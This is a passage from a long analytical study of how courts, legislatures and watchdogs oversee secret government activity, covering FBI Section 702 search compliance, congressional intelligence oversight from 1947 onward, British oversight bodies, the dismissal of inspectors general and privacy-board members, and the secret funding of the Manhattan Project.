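| Granted unchanged | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 0 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 250 | 257 |

The totals differ slightly because the second column includes applications for physical searches alone. The outcomes differ because the counts start at different stages. The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court objects, the government can rewrite or withdraw it. By the time the government files a final version, it usually knows what the court will accept, so an approval rate close to 100 per cent is nearly guaranteed.

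The effect is even clearer for business records. In 2025 the court approved all three final applications without changes, but it had already modified all three proposed versions. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which Congress has required since 2015, counts proposed applications, which is the better way to judge how strict the court is.

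The better count still leaves a lot out. A modification counts the same whether it corrects a date or forbids an intrusive technique. The statistics also omit weak applications that officials never submitted because they expected a refusal. And the court can modify a third of the applications it receives without learning that a sworn fact in one of them was wrong.

### Searching for Americans

Under Section 702, the court reviews the government's categories of foreign intelligence and the agencies' written procedures each year, but the agencies choose individual targets without its approval. The targets must be foreigners outside the United States, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that there are hundreds of thousands of them each year. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too.

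The FBI receives communications from only about 3 per cent of the targets, but its staff can search those communications for an American's name, phone number or email address. Under the current rules, staff must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find it, and avoid retrieving much else.

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review these searches and must report any violations to the court. They found few problems in the programme's first years but more and more from about 2016, many of them caused by FBI staff misunderstanding the rules. Many came from "batch jobs", in which a user runs a long list of names with a single justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches.

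In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The judge also criticised the FBI for not recording why it searched for particular Americans. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already required written reasons.

The FBI's first remedy failed. From 2019 it made users give a reason before viewing the results of a search for an American, but they could pick one from a drop-down list. In 2020 and 2021 Justice Department lawyers found improper searches for people arrested during protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the problems "substantial and persistent". It also said it "strains credulity" that, as the department had reported, the FBI went three months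 without once searching for an American solely to find evidence of a crime.

The FBI's software caused many of the violations. It searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, because its designers did not want staff to miss a threat. Many employees therefore broke the rules without knowing they had searched the data, and a ruling on what counts as a good reason to search could not have stopped them.

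### What reduced the violations

The number of counted searches for Americans fell sharply after 2021. The figures up to 2024 come from the inspector general, and the last figure comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal watchdog. The board's staff wrote the report when the board had too few members to vote on it.

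| Twelve months to November | Counted FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | New internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batches; users write their own reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists; new training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch; escalating penalties for careless searches |
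| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval before every search for an American; Justice Department audits them all |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the 2024 law |

The 2021 figure is a poor starting point for comparison because most of that year's increase came from large batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. But even from 2022 to 2024, the count fell by 95 per cent.

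The share of searches that did not meet the legal standard also fell. Department lawyers judged that 9.4 per cent of the searches they reviewed in 2021 were violations, compared with 3.1 per cent in 2022 and less than 1 per cent in the year after April 2024. The earlier rates are rough because the lawyers visited only some offices for short periods. In one later six-month period, the overall violation rate was 5.3 per cent, but it would have been 1.6 per cent without one analyst's mistakes.

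Congress asked the inspector general to identify which reforms had worked. The FBI had introduced too many at once to measure each one's effect, but two stand out. In mid-2021, it changed the default so that users had to choose to include Section 702 data, which prevented most accidental searches. Requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs seems to have stopped the largest violations. Reviewers had found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. After lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, reviewers found two batches that did not meet the legal standard.

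The inspector general also thought written reasons, training, penalties and approval for individual searches had probably helped. Written reasons made staff think before searching and gave auditors something to check. Some users had found ways to read results without entering a reason, so in 2023 the FBI began requiring one before the search could run. The inspector general could not tell whether making compliance part of senior managers' performance reviews had any effect.

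Most of these changes came before the 2024 law, which turned many of them from policy into statute. The FBI adopted some after criticism from the court and others on orders from the Justice Department's leaders. The court probably owed much of its influence to the yearly review, which let it check repeatedly whether the last remedy had worked. Still, almost three years passed between its ruling and the change of default, and the searches continued throughout.

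The FBI rarely punished anyone. Between June 2023 and November 2024 it judged more than 800 matters under its new penalty rules, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for a possible intentional or reckless violation. Staff still talked about "FISA jail", a reference to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In Feaver's model of military obedience, deterrence depends on the punishment people expect, and FBI staff may have expected much harsher punishment than the bureau imposed. Losing access to the data while awaiting a decision, sometimes for months, was also a kind of penalty.

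Such fear can deter useful searches as well as improper ones. FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were avoiding legitimate searches because of the paperwork, repeated audits and possible discipline. The department also had anecdotal reports of employees reading through messages by hand instead of searching them. None of the users whom the inspector general interviewed admitted to avoiding legitimate searches, and nobody has systematically studied why the number of searches fell. The fall is therefore evidence of a large change in behaviour, but a poor measure of how much of that change was desirable.

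Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These may all have been justified, but an overseer who watched only the total number of searches would have missed the increase.

### What the 98.6 per cent covers

In the year after the new law took effect in April 2024, the department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labelled as searches for Americans. They found 127 violations, which gives a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. The number of searches is higher than the yearly totals above partly because it includes repeated searches for the same term.

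Most of the violations were minor. Fifty-nine searches met the legal standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because the user had not obtained approval. Another 37 contained typing errors, and in 13 the user had not limited the search properly. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them, the fault that had made the earlier violations so serious.

The rate applies only to correctly labelled searches. The lawyers also sampled searches labelled as being for foreigners and found that 66, or about 0.6 per cent, were for Americans. One user following outdated guidance accounted for 37 of the 66. A mislabelled search can escape both the approval rule and the full audit, so a small error rate could matter if the FBI runs a great many searches for foreigners.

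Every search for an American now gets one review before it runs and two afterwards, one by the FBI's auditors and one by the department's lawyers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thinks this probably improved compliance. But the two later reviews are not fully independent, because both start from the FBI's logs. The department's lawyers also have no direct access to the FBI's systems, and they consult the auditors' worksheet before contacting a user. A second reviewer may well catch a mistake that the first missed in a logged search, but neither will catch a search that the system never recorded.

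Higher-level oversight has the same weakness. The inspector general accepted the department's legal judgements and did not check individual searches. The Board's staff then cited the inspector general's figures. The 98.6 per cent figure therefore comes from a single measurement, even though several overseers have endorsed it.

### The searches nobody counted

Around August 2024, the department's lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. A user could select a phone number or email address under surveillance, list the people in contact with it, and pick one to read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so the system did not log it or require the user to give a reason and get a lawyer's approval, even when the person was an American.

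The lawyers concluded that using the filter was a search and told the court. They had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025 and allowed it back later that year, after the FBI changed the system to record each use. They could not check past uses because the system had not recorded them. They thought most of those uses would have met the legal standard if the original search had, since the filter only narrowed the original search's results. But using it to search for Americans would probably have broken the rules on approval, written reasons and records.

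The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) treats the filter as a systematic violation. The Center, a legal advocacy group that wants the FBI to need a warrant before reading Americans' messages, argues that nobody can now know how many searches the FBI made in 2024, and that the reported improvement in compliance cannot be taken at face value. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the risk to privacy is probably minimal because, except in rare cases, the filter's results would have overlapped heavily with those of the broader search that came first.

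These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because one is about how many rules the FBI broke and the other is about how much harm it did. A compliance rate that includes uncounted acts is

(compliant counted acts + compliant uncounted acts) ÷ (all counted acts + all uncounted acts).

The hypothetical table below adds invented numbers of filter searches for Americans to the 9,089 audited searches. It assumes that all the filter searches broke a procedural rule, because the system never prompted users for approval, and that 5 per cent of them also failed the legal standard.

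| Uncounted searches for Americans (hypothetical) | Share of all searches that followed every rule | Share that met the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| 3,000 | 74.1% | 98.2% |
| 10,000 | 46.9% | 97.0% |

If there were 3,000 uncounted searches, more than a quarter of all searches would have broken a rule, consistent with the Brennan Center's concern. But more than 98 per cent would still have had a proper basis, which fits the view of the Board's staff. The second column depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent, which nobody can test without records.

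The Brennan Center is right that the published rate cannot describe the FBI's conduct as a whole while the filter was running. But "evasion" is too strong a word, because the inspector general's account contains no evidence that anyone built or used the filter to avoid the rules. The staff's argument also has a weakness, since picking one American out of a large collection is more intrusive than leaving that person's messages unread among thousands of others, even if the system had already retrieved them.

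By watching FBI staff use the system during visits and training sessions, the lawyers have periodically found functions that break the rules. An auditor who only reads logs could miss such functions for years.

### A secret opinion and an expired law

In March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year in an opinion that remained classified. The Brennan Center, relying on reports in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, says the opinion revealed that the FBI had been using another similar filter without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools. If these reports are correct, the 2025 count of 7,413 is also incomplete, and the problem is harder to dismiss as a mistake in one old system.

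The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to declassify the opinion within 15 days, in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden read into the record on 30 April. The government had apparently not published it by 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such delays are normal. The government took about six months to release the court's March 2025 opinion. But this time Congress was debating whether to renew the law, and the public could not read the court's latest findings on whether the FBI was obeying it. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* reported that supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the existing numbers.

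Congress twice extended its April deadline for renewing Section 702, first by 10 days and then by 45, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 expired the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called this probably the first meaningful lapse since the law began. Congress had still not renewed the law on 18 July, according to ModernAction's *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026).

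The surveillance continued because, under the law's transition rules, existing authorisations last until they expire, which News From The States puts at March 2027. The court can still supervise them. After that, without a new law, the government will generally need a court order for each target. Senator Chuck Grassley warned that companies might go to court sooner and that some collection could stop.

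An expiry date is one of the stronger tools a legislature has, because officials who want to keep a power must ask for it again. Congress used the 2024 renewal to put the FBI's reforms into law. It is less clear what an overseer gains by letting a power lapse. Shortly before the lapse, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might continue with less supervision by the court.

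Some safeguards may not last as long as the surveillance they were meant to control. The 2024 law's requirement that the Justice Department audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The FBI's internal audit office lost its separate leadership in 2025, and more than a dozen of its posts were vacant. The inspector general had only one year of results under the new law and declined to conclude that the improvement would last.

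### False evidence from MI5

The American court learned of the FBI's violations mostly from government lawyers who had a duty to report them. In an English case, the agency's opponent exposed its false statement to the court. In 2022 the British government asked the High Court in London to stop the BBC from identifying an agent of MI5, the domestic security service, whom the BBC accused of abusing his partner. MI5 told the court that it had followed its policy and neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC that the man was an agent. In fact an MI5 officer had confirmed it to a BBC journalist, who had a recording.

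In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had given false evidence. MI5 had apologised, and an internal inquiry and an outside review had both concluded that nobody had lied. The judges found serious flaws in how both were conducted and refused to rely on them. They called for a further investigation and left open whether to begin proceedings for contempt of court.

The BBC could expose the false statement because it was a party to the case and had its own record of the conversation. A target of the American court has neither advantage. Even an opponent in court could not have produced records of the FBI's filter searches, because the system had never recorded them.

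## Case histories: legislatures and intelligence agencies

Legislators who oversee intelligence agencies rarely have independent evidence like the BBC's recording. In the best-known American cases, the press reported the conduct before any committee investigated it, although some legislators usually knew some of it already.

| Secret activity | How the public found out | What legislators already knew |
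|---|---|---|
| CIA spying on Americans, up to 1974 | The *New York Times*, December 1974 | A few senior members had heard about many of the abuses |
| Arms sales to Iran and covert aid to Nicaraguan rebels, mid-1980s | A Middle East newspaper, November 1986 | Committee leaders had heard rumours of the aid network, and officials denied them |
| NSA collection of phone records, 2001–15 | *USA Today*, May 2006; Edward Snowden's documents, June 2013 | The intelligence and judiciary committees knew; other members could read a classified paper |
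| CIA secret prisons, 2002–09 | The *Washington Post*, November 2005 | Leaders of the intelligence committees had received briefings |

### A preference for not knowing, 1947–74

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, each chamber left oversight of it to members who already handled the armed forces and their budget. According to Van Wagenen, in *Critics and Defenders*, a history available from the CIA, usually only the chairs and senior minority members knew much about the agency's work. Each panel had one or two aides for intelligence, whose main job was to make sure the defence budget covered what the agencies needed.

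These legislators could probably have learned much more by asking. Senator Leverett Saltonstall admitted in 1956 that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that he "would rather not have" information on some subjects. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of the agency's operations abroad. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) reports that Stennis told him to go ahead with them, "but I don't want to know!"

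Johnson notes that the White House approved most of the CIA's activities in these years and that the subcommittees heard about them in outline. Some members had also heard about many of the abuses that later caused outrage. Van Wagenen says these members showed "selective amnesia" once the press reported the abuses.

### The inquiries of 1975 and 1976

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate and the House set up special committees, which Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike came to lead. Church's committee had far more capacity than the old subcommittees. According to the Senate, it interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents.

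The inquiries uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal opening of mail, and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. Church's committee also documented the FBI's Cointelpro programme, which ran smear campaigns from 1956 to 1971 against people ranging from civil rights activists to members of the Ku Klux Klan. But activists had already exposed part of that programme by burgling an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and sending the files to newspapers. The FBI ended Cointelpro the following month, so the committee did not stop it.

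The investigators can more plausibly be credited with ending the NSA's arrangement to get copies of international telegrams from cable companies. The arrangement began in 1945 and ended in May 1975, after they had started asking about it.

In 1974 Congress also passed the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, which barred spending on a covert action until the president had declared it important to national security and told the relevant committees. The following year it cut off money for secret military aid to a faction in Angola's civil war, which shows that legislators could stop an operation once they knew about it and controlled its funding.

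The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in May 1976. The House waited until July 1977, partly because someone had leaked the Pike committee's draft report to the *Village Voice*, which embarrassed members and made them doubt whether they wanted such a committee. In 1978 the committees passed their first intelligence authorisation act, and Congress created the surveillance court. A proposed 276-page charter defining what each agency could do failed because the executive branch opposed it. In 1980 Congress settled for a three-page act that required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed".

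The two committees have lasted half a century, but some of the limits have not lasted as well. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the surveillance court approval that the 1978 law required.

### Going around the rules in Iran-Contra

The 1980 act relied on officials to report their own operations. In the early 1980s Congress passed the Boland amendments, which restricted aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Staff of the president's National Security Council then created an organisation called the Enterprise to run covert operations with private money. Johnson writes that these officials denied the organisation existed when they met the leaders of the intelligence committees.

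In January 1986 President Reagan also approved arms sales to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. His written approval ordered officials not to notify the committees, which learned of the sales about ten months later. Some of the proceeds had gone to the Contras. Investigators also learned that officials had considered using money from the sales to pay for other covert programmes. The committees would then have had no budget to cut, which was their strongest sanction.

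Congress responded in 1989 by giving the CIA an independent inspector general, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* recounts. This gave Congress's intelligence committees a source inside the agency that did not depend on the director's candour.

The committees had less success with the notification rule. In 1990 Congress passed a bill requiring the president to report every covert action within 48 hours. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and the committees settled for notice "in a timely fashion", the wording already in the 1980 act.

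Those responsible for the Iran-Contra affair received light penalties. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of Oliver North and John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others. If Feaver is right that obedience depends on expected punishment, these penalties did little to deter further attempts. No similar scheme has come to light since, but one may have stayed hidden, as the Enterprise's organisers expected theirs to.

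### What a briefing for eight people can achieve

In extraordinary circumstances, the notification law also allows a president to give advance notice of a covert action to only eight legislators: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the president has had to show the decision to the rest of both committees within 180 days or explain in writing why not.

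The case for this arrangement is that some operations would put lives at risk if disclosed, and a president who had to tell two whole committees might tell nobody. The Pike leak gave that fear some basis.

But the legislators in these briefings usually cannot bring staff, keep notes or discuss what they hear, even with other members of their committee. Suppose an official tells a senator that a new interception programme is lawful and that its filters remove Americans' messages. The senator would need a lawyer to check the first claim and an engineer to check the second, but may consult neither. A senator who still objects can complain to the official or the president, but cannot cut the programme's budget without the votes of colleagues who don't know it exists.

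In 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless interceptions, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that, without access to staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. He kept a copy of the letter. The interceptions continued, and the *New York Times* revealed them in December 2005.

An agency can also use a briefing as political cover by later saying that Congress knew. In 2009 the CIA gave Bob Graham, the former Senate intelligence chairman, four dates on which it said it had briefed him about interrogation. Graham, who routinely recorded his daily activities in pocket notebooks, checked them and said that no briefing had taken place on three of the dates, and that the CIA then agreed. A legislator without such notes would have had only the agency's record to rely on.

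### Phone records that many overseers knew about

Far more overseers knew about the NSA's collection of phone records. From 2001 the agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of a large share of Americans' calls, but not what people said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection from 2006, under orders that had to be renewed about every 90 days.

That same year *USA Today* reported that the NSA had a huge database of calls. Phone companies disputed the story, the newspaper could not confirm all of it, and the collection continued for years. In June 2013 Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists one of the court's secret orders. The government quickly acknowledged that the order was genuine, and the public argument changed once people could read it.

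Members of the intelligence and judiciary committees had known about the programme for years. Before Congress voted to extend the law in 2011, the executive branch supplied a classified paper on the programme for all members of Congress to read. The House intelligence committee did not share it with the rest of the House, which included many newly elected members.

Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, had warned publicly that the government was interpreting the law in secret, but could not say how. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling the public.

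The court had also discovered serious violations. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking incoming phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton made the agency seek approval for individual searches for several months. But he let the collection continue, and the court did not write or publish a full explanation of why the law permitted it until after Snowden's disclosure.

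In 2014, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorise the collection, and Congress voted to end it the next month.

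That change has lasted. Under the replacement system, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones with the court's approval. The NSA shut this system down too, after discovering that it had received records it was not entitled to, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020. Overseers had found out what the agency was doing years before 2013, but the agency changed its behaviour only after the public also knew.

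### Reading the CIA's own cables

The Senate's study of CIA detention gave a committee much better information than any briefing could. From 2002 the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and subjected some to waterboarding, prolonged sleep deprivation and other brutal treatment. It briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees, but most members didn't learn the details until the day in September 2006 when President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

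In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The agency then let Senate Intelligence Committee staff read cables describing the same sessions, and the staff found that the treatment had been much harsher than the CIA had led them to expect. In 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole detention and interrogation programme.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff eventually had access to more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee's summary, published in December 2014, compared what the CIA had told Congress, the White House and the Justice Department with what its officers had written at the time. The CIA had said it held fewer than 100 people, but its records listed at least 119. The staff also checked 20 of the successes that the agency had most often attributed to harsh interrogation, and concluded that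 its account of every one was wrong in some fundamental respect.

The CIA accepted that it had run the interrogation programme badly and that some of its claims were inaccurate. It denied that it had deliberately misled Congress and maintained that the detainees had provided useful intelligence. The committee's staff had not interviewed the officers involved, partly because a criminal investigation was under way, and Republicans on the committee objected to this. Interviews might well have helped to settle what the interrogations achieved or what officials intended, but they matter much less to whether the CIA's statements matched its records.

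The committee's access still depended on the CIA. Contractors screened the documents first, and staff then had to work in a building the agency provided, on computers it had set up. In 2010 the CIA removed hundreds of documents it had already made available. The staff later found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of their findings, and the agency suspected that the staff were not supposed to have the review.

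In early 2014 the CIA searched the Senate Intelligence Committee's part of a shared computer network to find out how committee staff had got an internal review of the CIA's interrogation programme. The agency's director, John Brennan, at first dismissed accusations of wrongdoing. Its inspector general then found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. A review board he appointed recommended punishing none of the five. The inspector general, whose independent office Congress created after Iran-Contra, had exposed the improper access but could not impose a penalty.

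President Obama ordered the CIA to close its prisons in January 2009, before the committee voted to begin its study, so the study did not end the detention programme. It did add support for a 2015 law that limits interrogators throughout the government to methods in the army's field manual. A president who wanted to bring back waterboarding would have to change or break that law, whereas previously a new executive order might have been enough.

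### The agencies' complaints, and their defence of oversight

Some of the agencies' complaints about Congress are reasonable. Van Wagenen, who taught intelligence officers, sees "a certain amount of justification" in his colleagues' complaints that oversight was meddlesome and short-sighted and dragged them into party politics. Worries about leaks predate the US Constitution. During the Revolutionary War, a secret committee of the Continental Congress dismissed Thomas Paine from its staff for revealing that France was covertly helping the colonies.

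Party politics became a bigger problem over time. Johnson found that nearly all the intelligence committees' decisions had bipartisan support until the committees split over Nicaragua in the 1980s. Members became more divided along party lines after Republicans took control of Congress in 1995. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's nominee to run the CIA, withdrew in 1997 after bitter hearings. An agency head who expects one party to use disclosures for political attacks has good reason to reveal less, as does a chief executive facing an unfriendly board in Adams and Ferreira's model.

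Oversight has also helped the agencies. The committees supported laws that made it a crime to reveal the identities of intelligence agents, set procedures for handling secrets in criminal trials, and exempted some CIA files from freedom of information requests. Van Wagenen describes the committees as among the agencies' harshest critics but also "their strongest defenders".

That friendliness has a drawback. After 1980, by his account, the committees moved from trying to control the agencies to helping them do their work. In a 2002 interview that Johnson quotes, Graham said that Congress "should have been more demanding" about reform after the Cold War.

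Robert Gates, who directed the CIA from 1991 to 1993, gave a stronger argument for oversight in his memoir, *From the Shadows* (1996). He recalled that officials might have approved some wild schemes if they had not expected hard questions from Congress. This is one man's recollection, but he attended the meetings, and first-hand evidence of deterrence is rare.

### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is closer to the government than its American counterparts. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both Houses of Parliament, which then appoint them. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and its reports go to the prime minister before publication.

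Access to original documents made a large difference in Britain too. In 2007 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported that it had found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in the American programme of secretly transferring suspects. In a later inquiry, the committee saw many more of the agencies' records. In 2018 it described more than 200 cases in which British personnel had supplied questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. The committee ended that inquiry early because the government would not let it question officers who had been involved at the time.

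The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has shown some independence. In 2020 its members chose Julian Lewis as chair over the government's preferred candidate. The Conservative Party expelled him from its parliamentary group for several months, but he kept the post.

The committee's recent complaints are about more basic matters. In its annual report for 2022–23, it objected that it had not met a prime minister since 2014. In May 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned publicly that it had too few staff to do its work properly. He also objected that its office was part of the Cabinet Office, a department the committee helps to oversee. The government therefore had influence over both the committee's membership and the resources it needed to investigate.

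### How easily overseers can lose their jobs

An American president cannot dismiss members of Congress, but party leaders can change which members oversee intelligence. In January 2025 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, replaced Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House intelligence committee. Presidents have found it easier to remove overseers inside the executive branch.

President Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, saying he had lost confidence in them. One of them, Michael Atkinson, had alerted Congress to the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give it 30 days' notice of such dismissals, with "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to The Washington Times (2025).

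On 24 January 2025, days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that they received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to offices and computers. Eight of them sued, including the inspector general of the Defense Department, which contains the NSA.

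In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law when he fired the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them (Government Executive, 2025). She reasoned that losing another 30 days in office was not an irreparable injury, and that the president could remove them again after giving proper notice. The case continued over other remedies, and in July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial. On her reasoning, the 2022 law can delay a dismissal and force a president to explain it, but cannot prevent it.

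The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the phone records programme unlawful, lost all but one of its members at about the same time. On 21 January 2025 the White House asked the board's Democratic members to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and sued after the president dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). A third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat but did not join the lawsuit.

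LeBlanc and Felten had a difficult case because the law gives board members six-year terms but does not expressly stop the president from dismissing them, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explains. In May 2025, Judge Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone searches in 2009, still ordered that both be reinstated. He ruled that unlimited power to remove members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

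The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order on 1 July, less than six weeks after he issued it, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

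That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on 29 June 2026. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing FTC commissioners at will. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected members of many independent agencies.

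The Slaughter ruling does not clearly settle the privacy board's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court was concerned with powers such as issuing binding rules, deciding claims and suing in the government's name. The privacy board analyses counterterrorism programmes and writes reports, so its former members can argue that it has none of these powers. But the 1935 precedent was the main basis for protecting expert boards, and the privacy board's statute does not explicitly protect its members from removal. The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 17 November 2026.

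Congress still has ways to protect an agency's independence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members before an agency may act, which would let the Senate block action by refusing to confirm nominees. That could restrain a president who wants to use a regulator against private companies, but it would be little help to a watchdog meant to investigate the government. The privacy board already had such a rule, and dismissing three members was enough to stop it from voting on its own reports.

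## Case histories: secret weapons programmes

A weapons programme is harder to hide from legislators than surveillance, because it needs factories, workers and large sums of money that only Congress can provide. Even so, members of Congress have sometimes voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

### Paying for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The War Department drew the money from ordinary-sounding budget lines, one for the Army Corps of Engineers and another called "Expediting Production". In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the project through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson.

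Other members of Congress noticed that something was going on. The project employed 120,000 people, and constituents were telling members about waste and expensive housing. Robert Patterson, the War Department's second-ranking civilian, had to ask for the money. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) warned his superior, Henry Stimson, of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress.

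Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war spending decided to visit the Manhattan Project's site at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that Secretary of War Henry Stimson then persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

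The legislators who controlled the budget did little better. In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee to let him move more money into "Expediting Production". He told them in closed session that the president had ordered the project and that it was vital to winning the war. When they asked about the cost, he said $1.2 billion had already been spent. He declined to answer several other questions, and nobody on the subcommittee objected to the transfer.

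Representative Albert Engel was more persistent. A year earlier he had insisted on visiting the project to check the stories of waste, and Patterson had talked him out of it. Engel now threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met him and two colleagues, told them he did not know the nature of the project himself, and assured them eminent scientists and capable companies were in charge. He then advised Stimson to give Engel rough figures for land, roads, housing and industrial buildings before a House debate that week. Patterson thought this would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

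With those figures, Engel could have judged whether the Army was overpaying for land, but not whether the uranium plants would work or whether a bomb was worth the cost. Even with full disclosure, he would have needed a physicist to explain the plans, and many of the best-qualified physicists worked for the project. The rumours that reached Congress were similarly limited, because neighbours and workers could see the housing but very few of them knew what the factories were for.

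Secrecy also served a political purpose. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared that Congress would cut off its budget or subject its leaders to burdensome investigations after the war. His security system was much better at keeping out politicians than at keeping out Soviet spies, who passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The worst leaks came from people the project had trusted with its secrets. This weakens the claim that excluding legislators kept the bomb secret, though it does not prove that a few hundred of them would have kept quiet.

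### A committee with a right to know

After the war, Congress tried to make sure it would not be so ignorant again. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons and materials under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress reused for the intelligence committees in 1980. The committee could hire its own technical experts, and it handled atomic energy bills for both chambers.

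Congress later gave the committee more power over the armed forces. In 1954 it required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed as well. From 1958 any agreement to share military nuclear information or materials with an ally had to wait 60 days, during which Congress could veto it.

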